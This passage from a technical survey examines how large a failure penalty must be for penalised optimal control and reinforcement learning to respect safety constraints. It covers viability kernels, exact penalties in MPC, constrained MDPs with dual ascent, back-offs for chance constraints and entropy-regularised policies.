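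With $L=1$ and $v=0.2$, crossing the shelf takes five seconds. The viable position with the highest cost is at the ledge. For $\tau=1$ and $T=1$, driving from there to the far end has a cost of $1-e^{-5}$, or 0.993, and falling has a cost of $-0.632+0.368p$. The two costs are equal at $p\approx 4.4$, which matches the formula.

| Time to failure $T$ | Discount time $\tau$ | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|
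| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 295 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 59 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.4 |

A longer fall or a more short-sighted controller raises the threshold exponentially, because the penalty at the bottom is discounted over the duration of the fall. But a very far-sighted controller also needs a somewhat larger weight than one with $\tau=1.5$, because it barely discounts the five seconds of costs on the way to the far end, which makes the safe option look worse. As $\tau$ grows without limit, the threshold approaches 6, the undiscounted sum of the safe trip's cost of 5 and the fall's gain of 1.

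A weight slightly below the threshold can leave a large unsafe region. With $p=4$ and $T=\tau=1$, the optimal policy drives the robot off the ledge whenever it starts within 0.32 of the ledge, which is nearly a third of the shelf. Robots that start more than 0.55 from the ledge go to the far end even with no penalty, so a designer who tested only those starts would see no failures at any weight.

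In discrete time, the factor $e^{T/\tau}$ becomes $1/\gamma^{T}$, with $T$ counted in steps, and the formula gains a small term for the cost of the input that takes the state out of the kernel. If failure is 50 steps away, $1/\gamma^{T}$ is about 194 for a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1.65 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer who lowers the discount factor to speed up learning may therefore have to raise the penalty weight about a hundredfold.

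The threshold grows exponentially with the delay before the penalty, which also suggests penalising failure as early as possible. For the shelf robot with a five-second fall, the weight must exceed 295 if the penalty applies on the ground, but only 0.993 if the run ends with a penalty at the ledge. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that when one state from which failure is unavoidable leads to another, the first should be penalised. That first state is difficult to recognise. If a designer applies the penalty too early, it penalises states from which the system could still have recovered, and the controller becomes needlessly cautious.

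### Stage costs that make failure attractive

The shelf robot gains from falling only because the stage cost rewards it. No designer would choose that cost on purpose, but designers often reshape a cost to make learning easier, and this can have the same effect. Massiani and colleagues demonstrate this on a simplified satellite whose state is its distance from a planet and its radial speed. The satellite fails if the distance drops to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. Its small thruster can push inwards or outwards, and its task is to settle at a distance of 10. They compute the value functions by value iteration on a grid of 401 by 301 states, with one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.6.

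The simplest cost function assigns a gain of 1 at the resting point and zero everywhere else. Any positive penalty weight then works, because the satellite can reach the resting point from every viable state and no non-viable state yields a gain.

The first reshaped cost gives the gain whenever the distance is within 1 of the target, whatever the speed, so the learner doesn't have to find one exact state. But a satellite that passes through this range too fast to recover also receives the gain. The penalty weight now has to be 111, about a hundred times the largest stage gain. With a weight of 1, much of the doomed region already has poor values, but some doomed states still have better values than some viable ones.

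The second cost function is the square of the thrust, plus 1 whenever the speed is at least 2. The necessary penalty weight is even higher, at 136, although these terms seem to encourage gentle movement. In some viable states the system is already moving fast, and the time and thrust needed to recover add to the total cost, whereas crashing ends the run and prevents further costs from accumulating.

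Running costs inside the safe region favour early failure in any problem where failure ends the run. Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 per 0.1-second step until it reaches a destination 200 steps away, with $\gamma=0.99$. The safe trip has a total cost of 86.6. If the car can hit a wall at the next step for a penalty of 50, crashing has the lower total cost, even though the running cost was only meant to make the car hurry.

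Adding rewards inside the kernel or extra costs outside it never raises the threshold for the penalty weight and may lower it. These changes can still alter the task, since a controller that is safe under the reshaped cost may not be optimal under the original one. They also require at least rough knowledge of where the kernel lies.

Continuing the run after a failure only partly solves the problem, since the system can then collect gains after failing, and the weight must be large enough to offset those too. According to Massiani and colleagues, the theorem extends to this case with a higher threshold, because discounting bounds the later gains.

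### What the designer would have to know

The formula requires $M$, $T$ and $c$, which are all defined in terms of the viable or the doomed states, so computing them exactly requires the viability kernel. Computing $M$ also requires solving the constrained problem, which the penalty was meant to avoid. A designer who already knew the kernel could solve the constrained problem directly, without a penalty. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are often hard to obtain and present the formula mainly as a guide to how the weight scales.

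Larger weights remain valid in theory, so rough overestimates are enough, and one of the unknowns is easy to overestimate. Suppose every stage cost lies between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$. In discrete time, any safe continuation then costs at most $\ell_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that steps out of the kernel pays the charge at most $T+1$ steps later, so it costs at least $\gamma^{T+1}p$. It is therefore enough that

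$$p>\frac{\ell_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,T+1}}.$$

This bound depends on $T$ but no longer on $M$. For the weak-braked car, the braking time bounds $T$. A doomed car hits the wall before it can stop, even under full braking, so at speeds up to 30 m/s it fails within six seconds, or sixty steps. With stage costs of at most 1, a weight of 185 is enough for $\gamma=0.99$ and about 6,200 for $\gamma=0.9$.

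If the brakes yield only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the longest delay grows to 75 steps. The sufficient weight then rises modestly to 215 for the far-sighted controller, but to about 30,000 for the short-sighted one. A model error therefore raises the sufficient weight much more when the discount factor is small. For a robot with many joints or a chemical reactor, there may be no such simple way to determine $T$.

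Choosing a very large weight avoids the calculation and is safe when the value functions are exact. In numerical practice, however, Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient weight to work best, since large penalties can hamper exploration and make the problem ill-conditioned.

Ni and colleagues call finding a computable lower bound on the weight a significant challenge, and they use the early stages of training to obtain bounds for the final stage. The problem in that final stage has no discounting, so no exponential factor appears. They require the penalty for a violation to exceed the bonus for reaching the target. They also scale the running cost so that the total cost of a known constraint-satisfying policy is always less than the bonus. The total is then positive for a run that reaches the target safely and negative for one that breaks the limit, which again leaves a gap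 between the worst safe outcome and the best unsafe one.

The known policy comes from the preceding stage, which minimises arrival time and does use discounting. The penalty there must exceed the bonus multiplied by

$$\gamma^{-(t_{\max}-t_c)},$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the longest permitted run and $t_c$ the earliest arrival time without the state limit. For $t_{\max}=100$ and $t_c=20$, the multiple is 2.2 with $\gamma=0.99$ and about 4,600 with $\gamma=0.9$. The first training stage supplies an estimate of $t_c$, so the procedure is less circular than a formula based on the kernel. However, the theorem for the final problem assumes a policy that satisfies the constraints from every permitted start. In practice that policy comes from training, and trial runs supply the estimate of its highest cost, so an error in either one carries over to the weight.

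Another way to do without the kernel is to guarantee the requirement only for a limited time. De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a system that should enter a goal region by a deadline and stay there for a set number of steps. They maximise rewards, adding a bonus for each step inside the region and a penalty for leaving it. They choose the bonus and penalty so that every trajectory whose total reward exceeds a given threshold must have met the requirement. The penalty depends only on that threshold, the bounds on the rewards, the discount factor and the number of steps.

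The exit penalty can still become very large. Suppose that each step inside the region gives a reward of 1, the only other nonzero reward is the exit penalty, the discount factor is 0.9 and the discounted total must exceed 5. A guarantee of 50 steps then requires an exit penalty of about 870, and one of 100 steps requires about 169,000. The penalty grows with the length of the guarantee because De Lellis and colleagues compare totals measured from the start of the run, and an exit at step 100 is discounted 99 times. In the theorem about viable and doomed states, the comparison begins when the system leaves the kernel, so only the delay between leaving and failure matters. The bound from De Lellis and colleagues requires no model, but it does not show that the system can stay in the region.

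### The assumptions behind the theorem

Massiani and colleagues restrict the theorem to deterministic systems. They expect it to extend to systems with disturbances if the viability kernel is replaced by the invariance kernel, the set of states from which some control avoids failure whatever the disturbance does. For some systems this set is empty, so every controller risks failing. The theorem does not extend to problems that allow a small risk of failure, and they expect penalties to harm performance there. The proof also requires exact value functions, and they leave open whether a finite weight is enough for a neural-network approximation.

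The assumption of a bounded time to failure can be false even for a simple system. Suppose the state changes at the rate $x+u$, with an input between −1 and 1 and failure at $|x|=2$. The viability kernel is $|x|\le 1$, since further out the drift is stronger than the input. From $x=1+\delta$, the input $u=-1$ delays failure for $\ln(1/\delta)$ seconds, which is 6.9 seconds when $\delta$ is a thousandth and 13.8 seconds when it is a millionth. This delay grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks, so no finite $T$ covers all the states from which failure is unavoidable.

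In this system, a finite weight does not always suffice. The discounted penalty at $x=1+\delta$ can be as low as $p\,\delta^{1/\tau}$, which shrinks to zero at the edge of the kernel. Suppose the controller gains $|x|-1$ per second outside the kernel and nothing inside. With $\tau=0.5$, a small excursion gains about $\delta$ and incurs a penalty of $p\,\delta^2$, so for any weight, a small enough excursion is worthwhile. Although the penalty is fixed, it acts like the quadratic penalty in the static problem. With $\tau=2$, any weight above 2 prevents such excursions, although the theorem does not apply. For this example, a finite weight suffices only if $\tau>1$, and it must exceed $\tau/(\tau-1)$.

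The system in this example is Lipschitz, meaning the rates of change at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Engineers make this assumption for most smooth models. Massiani and colleagues note that their condition on values and the bounded time to failure both require dynamics that are not Lipschitz. They argue that Lipschitz models are often useful for control but unrealistic about the last moments before failure. Their example is a landing honeybee, which slows so steadily that in a smooth model it never touches the ground. Real bees land because their extended legs reach the surface first.

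Their remark seems too broad. If the car with weak brakes could also reverse, its equations would be Lipschitz, but every doomed state up to 30 m/s would still lead to a collision within six seconds. The difference comes from how the systems behave along the edge of the kernel. The car's trajectory there reaches the wall, while the unstable system can rest at $x=1$ forever, and trajectories from doomed states close to that point stay near it for a long time.

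A grid always satisfies the assumption because it has finitely many states. This is why the satellite example works, even though Massiani and colleagues note that its continuous equations violate the assumption. But the bound may depend on the grid. For the unstable system, a spacing of $\delta$ gives a $T$ of about $\ln(1/\delta)$. With $\tau=1$, making the grid ten times finer therefore multiplies the factor $e^{T/\tau}$ by ten.

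### The multiplier condition in model predictive control

The argument so far relies on a penalty of fixed size, which creates a gap between doomed and viable states. A penalty proportional to the violation need not create one, since a state just outside the kernel may lead to only a tiny violation. As in the static problem, whether such a penalty is exact depends on how its slope compares with a Lagrange multiplier. MPC designers encounter this condition when they soften a state limit. They soften limits because the controller must still produce an input even if a disturbance pushes the system to a state from which no input sequence satisfies every limit.

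Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the condition for convex problems. The original problem is to minimise $f(z)$ subject to $g_j(z)\le 0$ for each $j$, where $z$ contains the planned inputs and states. The softened problem allows each limit to slip by an amount $\delta_j\ge 0$ and adds $p\sum_j\delta_j$ to the cost. If the original problem has optimal value $f^*$ and Lagrange multipliers $\mu_j$, then every plan satisfies

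$$f(z)+p\sum_j\delta_j\;\ge\;f^*+\sum_j(p-\mu_j)\,\delta_j.$$

If $p$ exceeds the largest multiplier, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions. By duality, violating constraint $j$ by $\delta_j$ can lower the objective by at most $\mu_j\delta_j$. The penalty is larger than this reduction, so any violation makes the total worse than the constrained optimum $f^*$. Jerez and colleagues also add a quadratic term, which does not affect exactness but which they need to show that their solver remains stable in low-precision arithmetic.

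In MPC the multipliers change every time the controller solves the problem, because the problem includes the current state. For example, suppose the weak-braked car has a horizon of two 0.1-second steps and its cost is the square of the braking. At 0.5 m/s and 9 cm from the wall, the car must brake at 1 m/s² to stay out of the wall over the horizon, and the multiplier is 200 per metre. At the same speed but 5 cm from the wall, it must brake at the full 5 m/s², and the multiplier is 1,000 per metre. With a weight of 200, the softened controller still brakes at only 1 m/s² from 5 cm and plans to end up 4 cm inside the wall. Tuning the weight at 9 cm would not reveal this problem.

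The multipliers are so large because braking hardly changes the position within two short steps. Shortening the steps to 0.01 seconds raises the multiplier for full braking from 1,000 to 100,000. A weight that is large enough at one sampling rate can therefore be far too small at another.

For the penalty to be exact at every feasible initial state, the weight must exceed the largest multiplier over all those states. Jerez and colleagues observe that this value is generally unknown in advance and that designers treat the weight as a tuning parameter. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, proposed a procedure for finding a lower bound on the weight. According to Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, the procedure requires listing all possible combinations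 of active constraints, and Kerrigan and Maciejowski considered it computationally intensive. With 20 constraints over the horizon, there can be about a million combinations.

One could also search for the largest multiplier directly by maximising it over all feasible states, subject to the optimality conditions of the control problem. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) formulates this search but notes that it is difficult because the optimality conditions are non-convex and the set of feasible states is not always available explicitly. The fixed charge has the second problem too, since its formula requires the viability kernel. The paper suggests looking instead for the weight at which the penalty is so large that the solver can no longer detect changes in the original cost.

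For linear systems with quadratic costs, Falsone and colleagues avoid choosing a weight in advance. They treat the weight as a parameter, alongside the initial state, and compute the optimal plan as a piecewise affine function of both, with finitely many pieces. On the pieces that extend to arbitrarily large weights, the plan no longer depends on the weight, so these pieces give the limiting controller without the need to compute a limit numerically. For feasible states, that controller solves the original problem.

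From an infeasible state, the limiting controller first minimises the total violation over the horizon and then, among the plans that achieve this, the original cost. A large fixed penalty, by contrast, is the same for every failure, so when failure is unavoidable the controller can reduce the penalty only by delaying the failure, not by making it less severe. For a braking car, delaying the failure also makes it less severe, but a falling robot might gain a moment by keeping its legs tucked in when it should be extending them.

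More recent work often doesn't specify a value for the weight. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) relies on the penalty being exact for sufficiently large weights, and recommends choosing the weight according to the importance of violations. These criteria differ, since a weight that reflects how much a designer minds a small violation may well be below the multiplier. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* notes that a linear term that is too small may lose exactness, while a large one may be detrimental.

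Exactness is also a weaker guarantee in MPC than in the theorem about viable states. The softened controller produces the same plans as the hard-constrained one, so it can still steer the system into a doomed state if the horizon is too short.

For nonlinear systems, the multiplier condition is harder to establish. *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (2019) treats limits that must hold at every moment in continuous time. It concludes that verifiable conditions for exactness seem to require either very strong controllability assumptions or a linear system with convex limits. Exactness also depends on how the penalty combines violations at different times. Integrating them is convenient in practice, but the paper often proves exactness only for a penalty on the largest violation.

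Penalising the integral of the violation can fail to keep a trajectory within its limit, however large the weight. Suppose the trajectory follows a parabola that just touches the limit at its peak, and that raising the peak by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the cost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The violation is at most $\varepsilon$ deep and lasts for a time proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so its integral is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/2}$. At any weight, the reduction in cost is therefore larger than the penalty when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Sampling at fixed intervals can restore exactness, but the weight then has to increase as the intervals shrink.

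Approximate dynamic programming normally sums the penalties over time steps, because its Bellman equation adds up stage costs. To penalise only the largest violation, a designer would have to add a state variable that records the largest violation so far, which adds a dimension to the critic's input.

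## When a small risk of violation is allowed

The theorem on fixed penalties covers deterministic systems in which some controller can avoid failure with certainty. Random disturbances often make this impossible. Suppose a controller sets the temperature of a tank once a minute, the limit is 100 °C, and a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 °C shifts each result. The disturbance has no maximum, so every target carries some risk. Aiming at 97.7 °C keeps the risk to 1% per step, but the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 63%. To keep the risk over all 100 steps to 1%, the controller must aim at 96.3 °C. Any fixed target is certain to lead to a violation over unlimited time.

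A designer in this position has to decide how much violation to accept and how to measure it.

### Limits on an average

The most common formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which minimises one expected total cost while keeping another below a threshold $d$:

$$\min_\pi\ J_\ell(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\Big]\le d.$$

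Here $J_\ell$ is the expected total of the ordinary stage cost, and $c$ measures violation. For example, $c$ might equal 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere.

This limit applies to an average over runs, so individual runs can exceed it. If the budget is 25 per run, a policy that uses 30 in four runs out of five and 5 in the other meets it exactly. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) therefore uses a chance constraint, which bounds the probability of violation instead. Discounting further weakens the limit on the average. With $\gamma=0.99$, a system that is certain to fail at step 459 has a discounted risk of just under 1%.

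The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

$$L(\pi,p)=J_\ell(\pi)+p\,\big[J_c(\pi)-d\big],\qquad p\ge 0.$$

For a given $p$, the term $-pd$ is constant, so minimising $L$ over policies is the same as solving the penalised problem with $c$ as the measure of violation. The correct weight is now the Lagrange multiplier for the limit $d$.

### Why the right weight is not enough

Massiani and colleagues show with a two-state example that even the correct multiplier may not produce the correct policy. A system starts in a safe state. It can stay there at no cost, or take a risky action that gains 1 immediately and puts it in the failure set one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, so a failure at the next step counts as a risk of 0.1. The limit on the expected risk is 0.01.

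If the controller takes the risky action with probability $\theta$, its expected cost is $-\theta$ and its risk is $0.1\,\theta$. The constrained optimum is therefore $\theta=0.1$, with a cost of −0.1. (The calculation assumes that the controller chooses only once. If it chose again at every step, the best probability would be 1/11, and the rest of the argument would be the same.)

With a penalty, the expected cost becomes $\theta\,(0.1p-1)$. The last column of the table gives the minimum of the Lagrangian, which cannot exceed the constrained optimum.

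| Weight $p$ | Best probability $\theta$ | Risk | Minimum of $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.55 |
| 10 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |

With a penalty below 10, the controller always takes the risky action and exceeds the risk limit tenfold. With a penalty above 10, it never takes that action and gives up a gain that the limit allows. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the action has the same penalised cost.

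Strong duality holds here, as it does for CMDPs in general, so the highest value in the last column, over all weights, equals the constrained optimum of −0.10. This equality of costs does not identify the optimal policy. The minimisers at $p=10$ include both the optimal policy and one that always fails, so solving the penalised problem can return either.

The same thing happens in any CMDP with finitely many states and inputs. Plotting the cost and risk of every policy, including randomised ones, gives a filled polygon. Minimising a weighted sum of the two selects a corner of this polygon, or a whole edge if the weight matches its slope. The best policy that meets a risk limit usually lies partway along an edge, and no weight makes that point the only minimiser.

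The optimal policy of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) may need to randomise between a safe and a risky input. This is difficult in approximate dynamic programming because a greedy policy randomises only between inputs of equal value. The two inputs are tied at the correct multiplier, so a tiny error in the critic can make the policy always choose the risky input or never choose it. In general, the optimal policy of a CMDP also depends on how likely the system is to start in each state, whereas an ordinary value function gives one best input per state regardless of where the run began.

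The difficulty does not arise when the limit is zero, because any weight above 10 makes the safe action the only optimum, in line with the finite-weight theorem.

### Adapting the weight during training

The usual way to find the multiplier is dual ascent, which alternates between the policy and the weight. The algorithm improves the policy for the current weight, estimates how much risk the new policy runs, and then updates the weight by

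$$p_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ p_k+\eta\,[J_c(\pi_k)-d]\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises after a violation and falls when there is room to spare. Methods of this type are called primal-dual.

In the two-state example, a policy that takes the risky action exceeds the limit by 0.09 and raises the weight by $0.09\,\eta$. A policy that avoids it is 0.01 below the limit and lowers the weight by $0.01\,\eta$. Once the weight is near 10, training therefore produces about nine safe policies for every risky one. The average risk over training is 0.01, as required, but the final policy either always takes the risky action or never does.

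This kind of average guarantee holds more widely. Adding up the updates over $K$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]\ \le\ \frac{p_K}{\eta K},$$

so if the weight stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero. The inequality says nothing about any single policy. A designer who wants to rely on it has to store all the policies and draw one at random before each run.

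Even where the policy changes gradually, the weight tends to oscillate. Suppose that the policy has one parameter $z$, that the cost falls by 1 per unit of $z$, and that the limit is $z\le 0$. The correct weight is 1. Gradient steps of size 0.1 on both variables give

$$z\leftarrow z+0.1\,(1-p),\qquad p\leftarrow p+0.1\,z.$$

The weight keeps growing while $z$ is above the limit, so it is highest when $z$ gets back to the limit. The policy overshoots into the safe region until the weight has come down, then drifts out again. Each cycle takes about 63 steps and is 37% wider than the one before, until the rule that $p$ cannot be negative takes effect.

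Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute the oscillation of primal-dual methods to this lag. Their remedy is an additional penalty that responds immediately. Let $g(z)$ be the estimated excess over the limit for policy parameters $z$. If $g$ were linear, the shortest change in the parameters that removes the excess would have length $g/\|\nabla g\|$. Correcting all of it at once is too aggressive when the gradients are noisy, so they aim for a fraction $\alpha$, by adding the term

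$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0,g)^2}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

to the Lagrangian, with the denominator held fixed during each round of policy updates. During a violation, this raises the effective weight from $p$ to $p+\alpha g/\|\nabla g\|^2$. For an excess of 10, the increase is $0.4\,\alpha$ where the gradient has length 5 and $40\,\alpha$ where it has length 0.5. The correction is thus gentle where a small change in the policy has a large effect on risk. It vanishes once the policy meets the limit, so it does not move the solution as an ordinary quadratic penalty would.

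Under smoothness assumptions and with suitable step sizes, the method is guaranteed only to approach a point that approximately satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of a surrogate problem built around the current policy. An individual update is certain to reduce the violation only if the violation exceeds a threshold inversely proportional to $\alpha$, so smaller violations can persist.

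### Fixed and adapted weights in benchmarks

Early evidence came from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for learning under safety constraints. Massiani and colleagues support the use of penalties by citing a benchmark on this suite in which penalty methods outperformed a specialised constrained algorithm. But Belouadah and colleagues class the Lagrangian methods from Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as primal-dual, meaning that the penalty weight changed during training. On that classification, the result is evidence for adapted weights rather than a fixed penalty.

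Belouadah and colleagues ran a larger comparison on nine tasks from a later suite, Safety Gymnasium. In five tasks, a simulated robot should run fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the other four, it must reach a goal or a button without entering hazardous areas. The limit on the expected total cost was 25 per run. They trained each method with five random seeds and averaged the results over the last 100 rounds of training. The table shows four of the twelve methods.

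| Method | How it sets the penalty | Tasks with average cost above 25 | PointGoal: return / cost | HalfCheetah: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | Dual ascent plus immediate correction | 0 of 9 | 23.8 / 23.7 | 2,008 / 15.5 |
| PPO-Lag | Dual ascent | 4 of 9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 1,841 / 24.6 |
| IPO | Logarithmic barrier on expected cost | 8 of 9 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 1,826 / 23.8 |
| EPO | Penalty generated by a second network | 1 of 9 | 20.2 / 24.6 | 2,102 / 10.9 |

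The counts exaggerate some of the differences. In three of the four tasks where PPO-Lag exceeds the limit of 25, the 95% confidence interval includes the limit. The barrier method clearly exceeds it in six tasks. CSPO does not always have the highest return. On HalfCheetah, another algorithm that met the limit scored higher, at 2,871. CSPO also needed a hand-picked $\alpha$ of 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

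These figures are averages over runs and over the end of training, so they don't measure how often a single run went over 25. When CSPO violated the limit during training on three of the running tasks, it took an average of 2 to 7 rounds to get back below it. It was slowest where the constraint was steep, because its correction is weakest there.

Another problem with a fixed weight is that a value suited to one task may be useless in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest multiplier that preserves at least 75% of the return is 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 in two other tasks and 30 in the remaining two. When the method adapts the multiplier instead, the multiplier peaks on average at 25% to 46% of that largest value, usually within the first three episodes, and then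 slowly declines.

Adapting the multiplier does not always help. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compares fixed and adapted multipliers in a neighbouring field, where functions can be evaluated but not inspected. On two problems with four seeds each, the fixed multiplier did about as well on one and notably better on the other. The paper's explanation is that early estimates of feasibility are noisy and an adapted multiplier follows the noise. Dual ascent in control depends on similar estimates, since $J_c$ is estimated from a limited number of runs.

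### Adding the cost so far to the state

The state in a CMDP normally does not include how much of its budget the controller has used. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai et al., 2024) adds this amount to the state. A controller that has used 24 out of 25 halfway through a run can then act more cautiously than one that has used 2.

The extra variable also allows a more selective penalty. The Lagrangian penalises every unit of violation cost, even in runs that stay within budget. Jiang and colleagues apply no penalty until a run's total violation cost exceeds the budget $d$. At that step they add a penalty of $p$ times the total so far, and from then on $p$ times each further violation cost. The penalty for a run with total violation cost $D$ is therefore $pD$ when $D>d$ and zero otherwise. They also divide each penalty by $\gamma^t$,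 which cancels the discounting that made late penalties weak in the previous section.

They prove that above a certain weight, every optimal policy of this problem meets the limit on expected cost. The proof compares it with a policy that never exceeds the budget and therefore never pays a penalty. Let $C_{\text{safe}}$ be the lowest ordinary cost of any such policy and $C_{\text{free}}$ the lowest cost with no limit at all. The optimal penalised total is at most $C_{\text{safe}}$, and the ordinary part of it is at least $C_{\text{free}}$, so the expected penalty is at most the difference. Runs that exceed the budget therefore contribute at most $(C_{\text{safe}}-C_{\text{free}})/p$ to the expected use. If runs within the budget always leave at least a margin $m$ of it, on average over all runs, it is enough that

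$$p\ \ge\ \frac{C_{\text{safe}}-C_{\text{free}}}{m}.$$

This guarantee applies to the final policy, provided training finds an exact optimum. But if some policy uses exactly the full budget in every run, $m$ is zero and no finite weight satisfies the bound. The proof also assumes that some policy never exceeds the budget. Such a policy may not exist when the noise is unbounded, which was the reason for allowing some risk.

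The theorem guarantees a policy that meets the limit, but not necessarily the best such policy. In the paper's example, two routes each gain 8 and use 5 units, against a budget of 4, while a third gains 3 and uses 3. The controller must choose each route at least 10% of the time. The weight must exceed 2.5 with the Lagrangian, but only 1 with the selective penalty, before the controller favours the third route. In both cases it then chooses that route as often as allowed, 80% of the time, gaining 4 on average and using 3.4. (Jiang and colleagues report a use of 3.8, which does not match the figures for their routes.) The best policy would choose the third route half the time, gaining 5.5 and using exactly 4. Augmentation lowers the weight needed here, but the policy still chooses the third route more often than is optimal, overshooting as it did in the two-state example.

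A variant that penalises only the excess over the budget is more closely related to a constrained problem. For every weight, its solution is optimal under some limit on the expected excess. The weight determines that limit, but the designer cannot tell in advance what it will be.

One of their algorithms lowers the weight by 5% whenever no recent run has exceeded the budget, down to a set minimum. The theorem for a fixed weight therefore applies to this algorithm only while the weight stays above the threshold. On two navigation tasks with a limit of 15 and five runs per method, their augmented algorithm had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which imposes the limit on each policy update, had a similar return but exceeded the limit. The newer tests by Belouadah and colleagues do not include the augmented algorithm, but CPO again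 exceeded the limit, this time 25, on both tasks, with average costs of 26.9 and 27.4.

### Back-offs for a probabilistic limit

Process engineers more often want to bound the probability of any violation during a batch, since even a brief one can spoil the product. They use a form of constraint tightening in which, if the real limit is $g(x_t)\le 0$, the controller trains against $g(x_t)+b_t\le 0$. The margin $b_t$ is called a back-off. In the tank example, aiming at 96.3 °C is a back-off of 3.7 °C. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) notes that a large back-off wastes performance and a small one may not be safe. The aim is therefore to find the smallest back-off that keeps the probability of violation within the bound.

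Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, do this by repeated simulation:

1. Train a policy against the original limits, using a quadratic penalty with a fixed weight.
2. Simulate the policy many times. For each limit and time step, set an initial back-off equal to the gap between the average value of $g$ and a high percentile.
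3. Multiply all the back-offs by a common factor, retrain from the previous policy and simulate again.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the probability that a run satisfies every limit at every step. If the bound is too low, raise the factor; if it is higher than necessary, lower it. Then return to step 3.

Besides allowing for noise, the back-offs offset the small violation that a quadratic penalty leaves.

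The method was tested on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment. The controller sets the light intensity and nitrate inflow. It must keep the nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass below fixed limits, although three of the model's parameters vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10%. The target was a 99% probability of satisfying all limits, with 99% confidence, and the penalty weight was 10 throughout. The final policy reached this target and produced a pigment concentration of 0.159, about 8% less than the 0.172 produced without back-offs. The policy without back-offs broke the nitrate limit in the middle of the batch and the ratio limit towards the end.

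Unlike the CMDP and dual ascent, the method bounds the risk of the final policy over a whole run. The bound is statistical and applies to the simulated model, with its assumed distribution of parameters and starting states. A tight bound also needs many simulations. With the 500 that Petsagkourakis and colleagues used, the lower confidence bound on the probability of staying within the limits is 99.1% if no run violates a limit and 98.7% if one does.

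Testing many policies in turn lowers the confidence below the stated 99%. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 0.7% chance of completing 500 simulations without a failure. With twenty such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%. Running a new set of simulations on the chosen policy alone would restore the 99% confidence.

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) continued this line of work but replaced the joint probability with a separate one for each limit. This is safe because the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. It can also be very conservative, because if ten limits tend to be violated in the same few runs, the sum may be almost ten times the true risk.

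Back-offs avoid the jump seen in the two-state example when the risk changes gradually with the margin, as it does for the tank. They do not help when the only choice is between a safe action and a risky one, because there is no margin to adjust.

### Entropy and approximate safety

Another way to remove the jump is to reward the policy for being random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. To encourage exploration, soft actor-critic, a popular learning algorithm, subtracts the entropy times a factor $\alpha$, called the temperature, from the cost. The optimal policy then chooses each input with a probability that falls exponentially with the input's cost, so it never rules out any input.

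In the two-state example, counting only the entropy of the single choice, the probability of the risky action becomes

$$\theta=\frac{1}{1+e^{(0.1p-1)/\alpha}}.$$

At a temperature $\alpha$ of 0.1, the probability of the risky action is 0.5 for a weight of $p=10$, 0.1 for $p=12.2$ and 0.01 for $p=14.6$. A designer could choose the weight to match the risk limit, but the right weight depends on the temperature. If $\alpha$ rises to 1 while $p$ stays at 12.2, the probability rises to 0.45.

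*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the finite-weight theorem to entropy-regularised policies. These policies give every input some probability, so no finite weight makes them completely safe. But for any $\delta>0$ there is a finite weight above which the optimal policy, in any viable state, gives at most probability $\delta$ to each input that leads out of the viability kernel. A large enough weight also brings the policy as close as desired to the one that optimises the same entropy-regularised cost under a strict safety constraint. The proof extends the one for the original theorem.

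The probability $\delta$ applies to each decision, not to the whole run. If one unsafe input is available at every step and the policy chooses it with probability 0.001, the chance of leaving the kernel within 1,000 steps is 63%. The paper's second result is therefore more useful for a finished controller. For a large enough weight, the input with the highest probability is always safe, so a designer can train the random policy and then use only its most likely input.

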